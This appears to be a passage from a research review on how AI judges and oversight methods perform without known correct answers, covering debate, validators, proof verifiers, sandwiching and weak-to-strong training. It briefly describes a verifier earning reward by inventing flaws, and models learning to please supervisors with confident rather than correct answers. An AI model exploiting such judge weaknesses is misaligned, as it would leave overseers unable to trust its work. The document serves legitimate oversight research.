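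Finally, the researchers used the estimates to guide two systems that automatically search for better ways to organise a model's work on a task. The resulting workflows beat several designed by hand on GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts. This suggests that partial labels can guide improvement as well as measure it. However, the comparison slightly favours the resulting workflows, because the researchers tried guiding the search with both the raw rate and the corrected estimate and reported whichever worked better.

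No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues knew the correct answers and generated the ruled-out options from them, because collecting real superhuman tasks would have cost too much. The experiments therefore confirm that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show that real specialists would satisfy those assumptions.

### When the ruled-out options aren't uniform

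The formula needs the ruled-out option to be equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. To see what happens otherwise, let $c$ be the chance that, when the model is wrong, the ruled-out option is the one it picked. The estimate then comes out on average at

$$1 - (K-1)\,c\,(1-A)$$

This equals $A$ only if $c = 1/(K-1)$. For a model with a true accuracy of 70% on questions with four options:

| Chance that the ruled-out option is the model's wrong answer | Estimated accuracy |
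|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 33% (uniform) | 70% |
| 60% | 46% |

The failure in the top row is more worrying for oversight, and it could easily occur. Models tend to pick tempting wrong answers, which specialists may also find harder to reject. If specialists can decline to answer when unsure, the remaining labels will mostly rule out options that no good model would choose, making the model look better than it is.

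The protocol prevents this by choosing the specialist at random and requiring a yes or no. But a specialist who has to answer will sometimes be wrong, which also distorts the estimate. Suppose 2% of the ruled-out options are actually the correct answers, and these mistakes are unrelated to whether the model was right. With four options, the formula estimates a true accuracy of 70% as about 66%. With 16 options, it estimates about 50%, because it multiplies the extra matches by 15 instead of 3. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they point to existing variants of the method for such labels.

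A more basic problem is that uniform sampling requires a reliable specialist for every option. If those specialists exist, they can solve the question together by ruling out all but one option. The question then counts as superhuman only if it costs too much to ask them all. So the method mostly saves expert time on questions that a team could answer. If one option has no specialist, the team may be unable to solve the question, but the sampling is no longer uniform.

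The organisers can also grade a single model with less work under the same protocol. If the model answers "heart disease", they can ask the cardiologist whether that is correct, and a reliable yes or no settles it without a formula. Random sampling makes more sense when many models will answer the same questions, because the labels don't depend on any one model's answers and people can reuse them.

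Yin and colleagues suggest that the idea could extend to some open-ended work. For example, when software fails for an unknown reason, engineers responsible for different components can each confirm that theirs didn't cause the failure. This partial knowledge is useful and could go in an AI judge's prompt. But knowing that the payment system didn't cause the failure only lets the judge reject answers that blame it, while a full reference answer would also help the judge recognise the right one.

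### What premise 2 still covers

Premise 2 is too strong, but a weaker version survives these cases:

**(2′)** People can get a correct reference answer only if they can solve the task or have a practical procedure that they can reasonably trust to produce or confirm one in time to use it.

To get a correct reference answer, people need a procedure that produces one and good reason to trust that procedure. The second requirement keeps this claim from being a truism. A model may already have written the correct answer to a hard question, but that isn't enough if people can't distinguish it from the model's wrong answers. People also have to understand the question well enough to know that the procedure has answered the one they meant.

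Conclusion (A), that reference-guided judging is unavailable on superhuman tasks, therefore holds only for those without such a procedure. It may stop applying to much of mathematics as formalisation takes less work, and it may not apply to some scientific questions that a quick experiment can settle.

Strategy advice usually has no correct reference when experts can't work out the answer themselves. A government deciding how to respond to a rival's new weapon can't try each response and compare the results, and by the time the outcome of its choice is clear, the judge's verdict will be of little use. Experts can still check the facts and calculations in the advice, but the recommendation can be bad even if these are all correct.

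Research judgement is similar. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. Lean can check a proof of the lemma, but not whether a research programme is worth five years of a laboratory's time.

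The restated premise also covers long arguments in prose that nobody can formalise and no affordable team can check, such as a 1,000-page case that a new reactor design is safe. Specialists can examine the chapters on metallurgy, software and earthquakes separately. But the conclusion also depends on whether the chapters' assumptions are compatible and whether the case leaves out a way for the reactor to fail.

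## Judging answers when no correct answer is known

An AI judge assessing strategy advice or a 1,000-page safety case may have only the question and the candidate answer. Under Premise 1, it can then be reliable only if it can answer the question itself. Future models could be able to do this, since models have already proved conjectures that mathematicians couldn't.

Without gold labels, the people relying on the judge usually see only whether it accepts the candidate answer. The judge will accept if it and the model that answered are both right, or if both have made the same mistake.

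### Shared mistakes

Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

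Suppose a judge model answers each question itself and marks any different answer wrong. If the judge and the candidate model both fail the same 15 of 100 four-option questions, and each picks its wrong answers at random, they will pick the same wrong answer on about 5, and the judge will mark those correct. If they pick the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15, the judge will mark 9 wrong answers correct. When Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the key in this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the judge's own company.

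More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because questions that two strong models both miss tend to have one very tempting wrong answer. Even if so, the problem for oversight remains, because a frontier model would give the tempting answer and a frontier judge would accept it. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

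Asking several judges helps less than it seems to. By a standard formula, $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine, which makes them worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the value above $1/\rho$, or about 4.8 and 2.6 in these two cases. In the nine-judge test, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

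Both studies needed gold labels to find the errors. The remedy that Hossain and colleagues recommend also needs them, because it uses a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes.

### Validators for unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried AI judging on questions with no known answer. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They narrowed these to 33,916 using rules about age, views and votes, then to 7,685 using AI ratings of clarity and difficulty, and then to 500 through human review. Most of the 500 are scientific or mathematical, but some involve tasks such as identifying a science-fiction book from part of its plot.

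The researchers call their judges validators, because the aim is to rule out bad answers before an expert spends time on them. The main validator has three stages:

1. A model reads the candidate answer, infers what question it answers, and compares this with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It decides whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage runs three times, and a single failure rejects the answer.

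The researchers measured the validators' accuracy on a surrogate test set of 500 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. They did not show the validators the answer key, and they had five models write the candidate answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts.

| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
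|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three stages | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, three stages, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

The best validator's 85.4% accuracy is lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The percentages imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, and that the validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.23. The judges tested by Krumdick and colleagues averaged a kappa of 0.12 without a reference on finance questions they couldn't answer, and 0.65 with one.

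Even so, the validator would save an expert time. Forty answers chosen at random would include about five correct ones, and the 40 it accepted included 16. As a final verdict, though, its acceptance was wrong more often than right. (Some of the 24 false acceptances may be the fault of the key, since experts dispute about 15% of the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*.)

Stricter checking didn't reliably help. When o3 ran each check five times instead of three, precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%, although with so few correct answers the fall in precision could be due to chance. The top-ranked model also depended on the validator. Four of the five answering models came first under at least one of six validators, so Nie and colleagues warn against using validators to build leaderboards.

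Their case for validators rests partly on evidence that models check answers better than they produce them. The strongest model, o3, answered about 20% of the questions correctly but correctly judged about 65% of other models' answers. This gap is less impressive than it sounds, because if the other models did about as badly as o3, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

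On the 500 unsolved questions, o3-pro did best, with 75 answers that passed the validator. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one passing answer. Experts, including some who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer to 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator couldn't look up.

That is a success rate of 11%, well below the precision of 31% to 40% on the surrogate questions. The checked answers aren't a fair sample, because experts can refute a wrong answer more easily than they can confirm a right one. Depending on how many of the answers to the 53 unchecked questions are correct, the true rate could be from 7% to 44%. The ten confirmed answers are still an achievement, since those questions had gone unanswered for at least two years, but people could trust them only after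 experts had checked them.

### Testing a solution by its consequences

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a solution to a hard problem by having a model use it on related problems whose answers are known, instead of asking a judge to inspect it. If the solution is correct, its method should help the model solve the related problems.

One of their questions asks for a number associated with an algebraic structure called the Coxeter system of type $D_8$. A correct solution counts the structure's "left cells" and gets 11,504. A wrong solution confuses these with another kind of object and gets 170. A related question asks for the corresponding number for type $E_7$, where the answer is known. A model that copies the wrong solution's method will probably get this question wrong too, and the mistake can be found by comparing its answer with the known one.

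The score of a candidate solution $C$ is

$$\hat U(C) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{jt}$$

where $m$ is the number of related questions, $T$ is the number of attempts at each, and $v_{jt}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ at question $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. In every attempt, the model has the original question and the candidate solution in its prompt.

The researchers tested this on 70 research-level problems written by mathematics faculty, who also wrote 122 related questions. Each problem had nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect, all checked by hand. The researchers compared the method with AI judges that rated each solution from 1 to 10, and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The judges rated each solution 64 times so that they used as much computing as the new method.

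| Model | Top-ranked solution is correct: judge | Top-ranked solution is correct: consequences | Pairs ranked correctly: judge | Pairs ranked correctly: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, and ties receive partial credit. The best reward model ranked the correct solution first 65% of the time, compared with about half the time for random ranking.

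The judges were particularly bad at recognising solutions by human experts, which are often terse. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems as a judge, but on 83% when it scored solutions by the results of using them. Of 112 wrong solutions that it overrated as a judge but marked down by the second method, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. A judge may accept a polished summary without these steps, but a model that has to apply the method can't fill them in.

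These results are the closest thing so far to a counterexample to premise 1. On problems that the models almost never solved, their ratings as judges still separated correct from incorrect solutions a little, and the scores based on consequences separated them much better. But a method that picks a wrong solution about a quarter of the time, when nearly half the candidates are correct, isn't reliable. The test also guaranteed that each problem had some correct solutions, and if all nine candidates had been wrong, the ranking would still have put one of them first.

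The method still needs reference answers, but for easier, related questions. The mathematicians received about $600 for each problem with its related questions and solutions. The researchers also tried cheaper related questions that software had derived from published papers or that Gemini 3 Pro had written. GPT-OSS-20B's share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 51% to 62% on one set and from 49% to 70% on the other. But the answers to those questions came from agreement between three AI models, which could share a mistake, and an AI judge labeled the candidates. The researchers accept that this data alone can't establish that the method works.

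The related problems also have to be hard enough. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B ranked a correct solution first 94% of the time when it judged the solutions directly, and 86% of the time when it scored them by how much they helped it solve related problems. The second figure was probably lower because the model could solve the related problems whatever solution it had seen. Usefulness also differs somewhat from correctness, since a solution with the right method and an error in the last line could still help with related problems, while a correct solution that relies on a trick specific to one case might not.

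### Training on easier questions

Developers could also train a judge on easy questions that have references, then use it on harder ones that don't. This relies on easy-to-hard generalization, in which training on easy tasks improves a model's work on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging results from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that models that answer questions might not generalize this way, but that reward models, which judge the answers, could.

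Kordi and colleagues' own experiments are less encouraging. They used the results of thousands of models to estimate how hard each question was in six benchmarks. In their formula, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

They divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on adjacent levels and less on more distant ones. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse than it was without any. The difficulty estimates were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade. A developer who trains a judge on questions that people find easy may therefore be wrong about which questions are easy for the judge.

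*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports better results on tasks such as planning, where hard problems are longer versions of easy ones. Training on the easy problems improved performance on the hard ones with all but one training method, although models still did worse as the problems got longer.

Both of these studies trained models to answer questions, so they don't directly contradict Sun and colleagues' finding about reward models. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) did test a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, on mathematical answers that are hard to verify, and concluded that reward models trained on checkable answers can generalize to hard-to-verify ones. But questions with answers that a simple rule can't check aren't necessarily harder.

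The problems of Son and colleagues are much harder, and one of their baselines was AceMath-72B-RM, a larger model from the same family. It ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one in only 21% of pairs, when random scores would manage 50%. Son and colleagues attribute the reward models' poor showing to their much smaller computing budget. That could explain a result close to 50%, but not one so far below it. AceMath seems to have learned preferences that point the wrong way on research mathematics. (The researchers also had to stretch the reward models to handle longer texts than they were built for, which may have contributed.)

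All these tests used gold answers to score the results on the hard questions. For questions harder than any with known answers, a developer has to assume that the judge's skill still carries over. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that this becomes less likely as the gap in difficulty grows.

### Verifiers that look for flaws in proofs

A reader can sometimes see that a proof is wrong without knowing a correct one, for example because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find such flaws without reference solutions:

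1. Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The developers then trained a verifier to predict these scores, with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's.
2. A verifier can earn this reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. Experts therefore also scored its critiques, and the developers used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. With the meta-verifier's ratings added to the reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, according to the meta-verifier itself.
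3. The developers trained another model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly.
4. As the proofs improved, the verifier examined each new one many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the critiques held up, and full marks if none did. Unclear cases went to experts or were thrown out. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

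The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, and each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 automatic checks.

The verifier was evidently good enough to train a strong prover, but competition scores don't measure how often it accepts a bad proof. Repeated checks protect only against random oversights. If a verifier has an independent 90% chance of missing a flaw on each check, it will miss the flaw in all 64 checks with probability $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. If it cannot recognize that kind of flaw, it will miss it every time. Shared mistakes are a particular concern because the same model wrote and checked the competition proofs.

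Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. The verifier worked without reference solutions, but experts provided gold labels to train it and confirm the results. Human graders may also rely on references. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of human-graded proofs, graders saw a reference solution whenever one was available.

Later projects try to reduce the human labor. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains on a large set of labels that people audited. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trains verifiers that no longer need Lean. These verifiers beat ones trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from Lean, because the human labels were for different material and the new verifiers may have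 benefited just from training on proofs.

Two studies suggest that automatic proof grading is still weak. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that graders without a reference are worse at assessing partial progress on problems they have trouble solving, as premise 1 would predict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems and tested 20 models as graders. The two human annotators agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily, and none of the models agreed with the human grades that closely. The test set had only 48 solutions, too few to rank the models precisely, but planted errors are a good test of whether a grader has followed the argument.

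### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge that can't find a flaw may still recognise one when another model points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with a simple kind of debate. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

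The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Test cases and hidden solutions determined whether each answer was labelled correct, and the judge didn't see these labels. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge gains little by accepting everything.

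| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's own success rate | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 |

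The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate worked, the share of incorrect answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. A critic can, for example, name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can check that input without being able to write the program.

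Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic tells it. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. The judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. It mostly summarised what the others had said. The study had only five pairings, so some broader difference in ability could explain the pattern equally well.

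The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique, which takes much less computation than a full debate.

Other recent results are mixed. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing against each other. This approach beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges and did about 3% worse for stronger ones. The best format seems to depend on the judge, and developers need questions with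 known answers to find out which suits theirs.

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge, but that check also needs gold labels. For strategy advice, a developer would have to run it on something like programming problems and assume that the result carries over, which the researchers call a hypothesis.

Debate also doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes. In all five pairings, the same model played both proposer and critic, and when the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than objected to a right one. In those cases, the judge read two arguments for a wrong answer, both from the same stronger model.

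## Whether results measured with gold answers overstate oversight of frontier work

Conclusion (B) of the argument is that published results overstate how well AI judges will oversee frontier work. Whether they do depends on how researchers used the gold answers. If a developer tests a judge with correct references in its prompt and later runs it without them, the test result will usually be too high, sometimes by a lot. If researchers used the gold answers only to score the judge, the result may be too high or too low.

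### How tests differ from frontier work

A judge may be tested with a reference answer and then used without one. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, uses GPT-5 as a judge with the gold answer in its prompt and calls this standard practice in recent evaluation work. To check the judge, the researchers compared it with a simple rule that marks whole-number answers, and the two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can recognise "the answer is 35" as a match for "35", but it doesn't show how well GPT-5 would mark the mathematics without the gold answer. *Judging Against the Reference* defines an ideal judge as one that follows the reference in its prompt, so tests of this kind mostly measure how well a judge compares an answer with a reference.

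The test may also contain more questions that the judge can solve than frontier work does. When Elasky and colleagues looked for hard tasks for their debate experiments, they found that most available benchmarks either had unreliable labels or were saturated, meaning that models already solved nearly everything. A judge can usually answer the questions on a saturated benchmark itself. But the surrogate questions that Nie and colleagues used for their validators were probably harder than most of what people ask AI systems.

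Finally, every question in a test with gold labels has a known answer, so such a test cannot include superhuman tasks whose answers nobody can confirm. It can include a few other superhuman tasks, such as the Erdős conjectures that models have proved in Lean, but people need an AI judge least for those.

### A hypothetical judge

Suppose a judge without references gives the right verdict on 95% of the questions it can answer itself and 60% of the questions it can't. With a correct reference, it gives the right verdict on 94% of both. These numbers are invented, but Krumdick and colleagues found the same general pattern, with references helping most on questions the judge couldn't answer.

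If 90% of the test questions are judge-solvable, the judge's accuracy without references is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$$

If only 20% of the questions in frontier work are judge-solvable, its accuracy there is

$$0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 67\%$$

| | Test, 90% judge-solvable | Frontier work, 20% judge-solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 91.5% | 67% |
| With correct references | 94% | 94% |
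| Gain from references | 2.5 points | 27 points |

A developer who tests the judge with references but deploys it without them expects 60 wrong verdicts per thousand and gets 330. A more careful developer tests the judge both ways, finds that references add only 2.5 points, and concludes that they aren't worth the expense. Both measurements are accurate for the test questions, but the first developer overestimates how well the judge will do in deployment, and the second underestimates how much it depends on references.

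Checking for one difference at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Removing the references on the easy test costs 2.5 points, and switching to frontier questions with the references in place costs nothing. Doing both costs 27 points. If $s$ is the share of judge-solvable questions, the gain from references in percentage points is

$$94 - \big(95s + 60(1-s)\big) = 34 - 35s$$

This is −1 when the judge can solve every question, so a test with only such questions would make references look slightly harmful.

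The 67% also assumes that the judge does as well on superhuman questions as on questions with known answers that it got wrong. If its accuracy on the unsolvable questions in frontier work were 45% instead of 60%, its overall accuracy on frontier work would be 55%, and if it were 75%, the overall accuracy would be 79%. The developer can't measure that accuracy or the 20% without trusted answers.

### Sandwiching

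In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design, known as sandwiching, that keeps the experts' answers from the overseer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the idea and ran a first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts have to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts assess the results only at the end.

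Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model is trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on plenty of nonsense. People with no medical training might ask it the same question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Clinicians would then grade the accepted answers. The aim is to find oversight methods dependable enough for people to eventually use without the clinicians.

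Bowman and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One group of participants answered exam questions from MMLU. Another answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is too short to read the story. Participants could ask the assistant anything. Some asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether its answers were consistent. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

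| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, best prompt | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, estimates from earlier work | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone, so a weak overseer can get useful work out of an unreliable model. But they were too confident. On MMLU, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and only 81% of those answers were right. Participants sometimes believed a plausible false claim from the assistant because they didn't know enough to check it.

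The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each task who did very well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because someone who knows more than the model can't play the non-expert. But this removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

Sandwiching accounts for the missing reference because the overseer gives a verdict without first seeing the correct answer. Bowman and colleagues weakened this safeguard a little by showing participants the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Participants' accuracy with the assistant improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, so the feedback probably didn't raise the scores much. But an overseer of superhuman work would have to decide without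 such feedback whether a method was reliable.

The design also makes the questions somewhat harder for the overseer. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 57% on four-option questions means they knew about 43% of the answers. The researchers can't tell how well participants oversaw the assistant on the rest, because that would require each person's unaided answer to the same question, and the assisted and unassisted conditions used different questions.

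Sandwiching experiments can't include tasks that the experts can't solve, because someone has to score the results. Bowman and colleagues accept that their results don't justify using the method they tested to oversee more capable future systems.

The same design works with a weaker AI judge in place of the non-experts. The debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues come close to this. Their puzzles were about as hard for the judges as the hypothetical frontier work above but still had known answers.

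### Training strong models on weak labels

If people can't label hard answers reliably, a strong model might still learn to judge well from their unreliable labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a weak model standing in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on gold labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
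2. They trained a much stronger model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on gold labels, to see how well it could have done.

They then measured how much of the difference between the weak supervisor and the best case the strong model had made up:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

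PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the one trained on gold labels scores 90%, the PGR is 50%.

In language tasks such as judging sentiment or ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training method reinforced the strong model's own confident answers. In chess, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

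The results were worst for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. A reward model is a kind of AI judge, so this task is the most relevant to oversight, although it measures preference rather than correctness. Extra training on the same conversations, without the preference labels, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points.

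Burns and colleagues also found that gold labels can help even if the model never trains on them. The strong model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. When the researchers used gold labels only to choose when to stop training, the PGR rose by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 in language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. They also checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. A developer working on superhuman tasks couldn't make these checks, so hiding the gold answers from the judge isn't enough to make an experiment match that developer's situation.

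### Why the real case may be harder

Burns and colleagues describe two important differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, and both could make the results too optimistic.

Future models may copy their supervisors' mistakes more easily. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing will be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. If human graders prefer confident answers, for example, it may learn to give confident answers instead of correct ones. The strong models in the experiments had no such training in predicting small models, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

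The strong models had also probably seen humans do similar tasks during their original training, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge the models already had from human text. Superhuman knowledge won't be in human text, and it may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues began to address this problem by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. That model still did much better than AlexNet.

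Newer work tries to avoid learning from the wrong labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify when it needs the weak labels. The method worked in all the paper's experiments, but the strong and weak models differed only in size, while future models may also differ in how they reason and plan. *Trust Functions* (2026) looks for ways to tell which weak labels to trust and has "near-lossless" in its title. If that result holds up widely, it removes much of the performance gap that Burns and colleagues measured. But researchers still have to compare the trusted labels with gold labels to find out whether a method trusted the right ones.

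Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for caution as well in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They analysed both training on weak labels and having a model refine those labels first. Under assumptions that researchers commonly make about refinement, neither approach can eliminate all error. The result doesn't rule out other methods, and an ideal procedure could do better, although it might take an impractical amount of computing.

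*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods for bringing out a model's knowledge without reliable human labels. It covers cases where another feature of the text stands out more than its truth, where one kind of answer is much more common than the other, and where the task is impossible. All the methods did worse when another feature stood out, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several methods helped only partly. According to the paper, success on benchmarks may not carry over to real use, where failures could go unnoticed without correct labels to reveal them.

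### Getting closer to superhuman questions

Some tasks that people do badly still have recorded answers, so researchers can use them to test whether a method does better than its human supervisors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses gender prediction, at which models are much better than people. Human labels were right on only 60% of the test set. The paper's method, which uses no human labels, elicited more of the models' ability than prompting them with those weak labels did.

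This kind of test is useful because the gold answers don't depend on human skill. But such records exist only for certain questions, and success on one of these questions doesn't show that the method works on others. The researchers also built a task that the method was bound to fail, where they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, the model had no way to discover this rule, and it did no better than random guessing. Similarly, a judge of strategy advice might consistently apply its own standard of good advice, even if the government asking for the advice needs something else.

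Researchers can also test a judge without gold answers by checking whether it contradicts itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, showing each pair in both orders. For each question, they calculated the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, and counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

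Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Checking for consistency can reveal some bad judging on superhuman tasks, because people can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. But it can't show that a judge is right. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and in the gender-prediction task, the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

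Feng and colleagues found that their consistency scores correlated strongly with scores on two benchmarks with gold labels (0.80 and 0.89 for the share of inconsistent pairs). So among today's judges, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. That correlation comes from questions with known answers and might not hold for questions without them.

### Why judges may be better than they look

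Some published results probably make judges look worse than they are, because the gold labels contain mistakes. Suppose a judge without references gives the right verdict 90% of the time, but 10% of the gold labels are wrong. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the judge will match the labels on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

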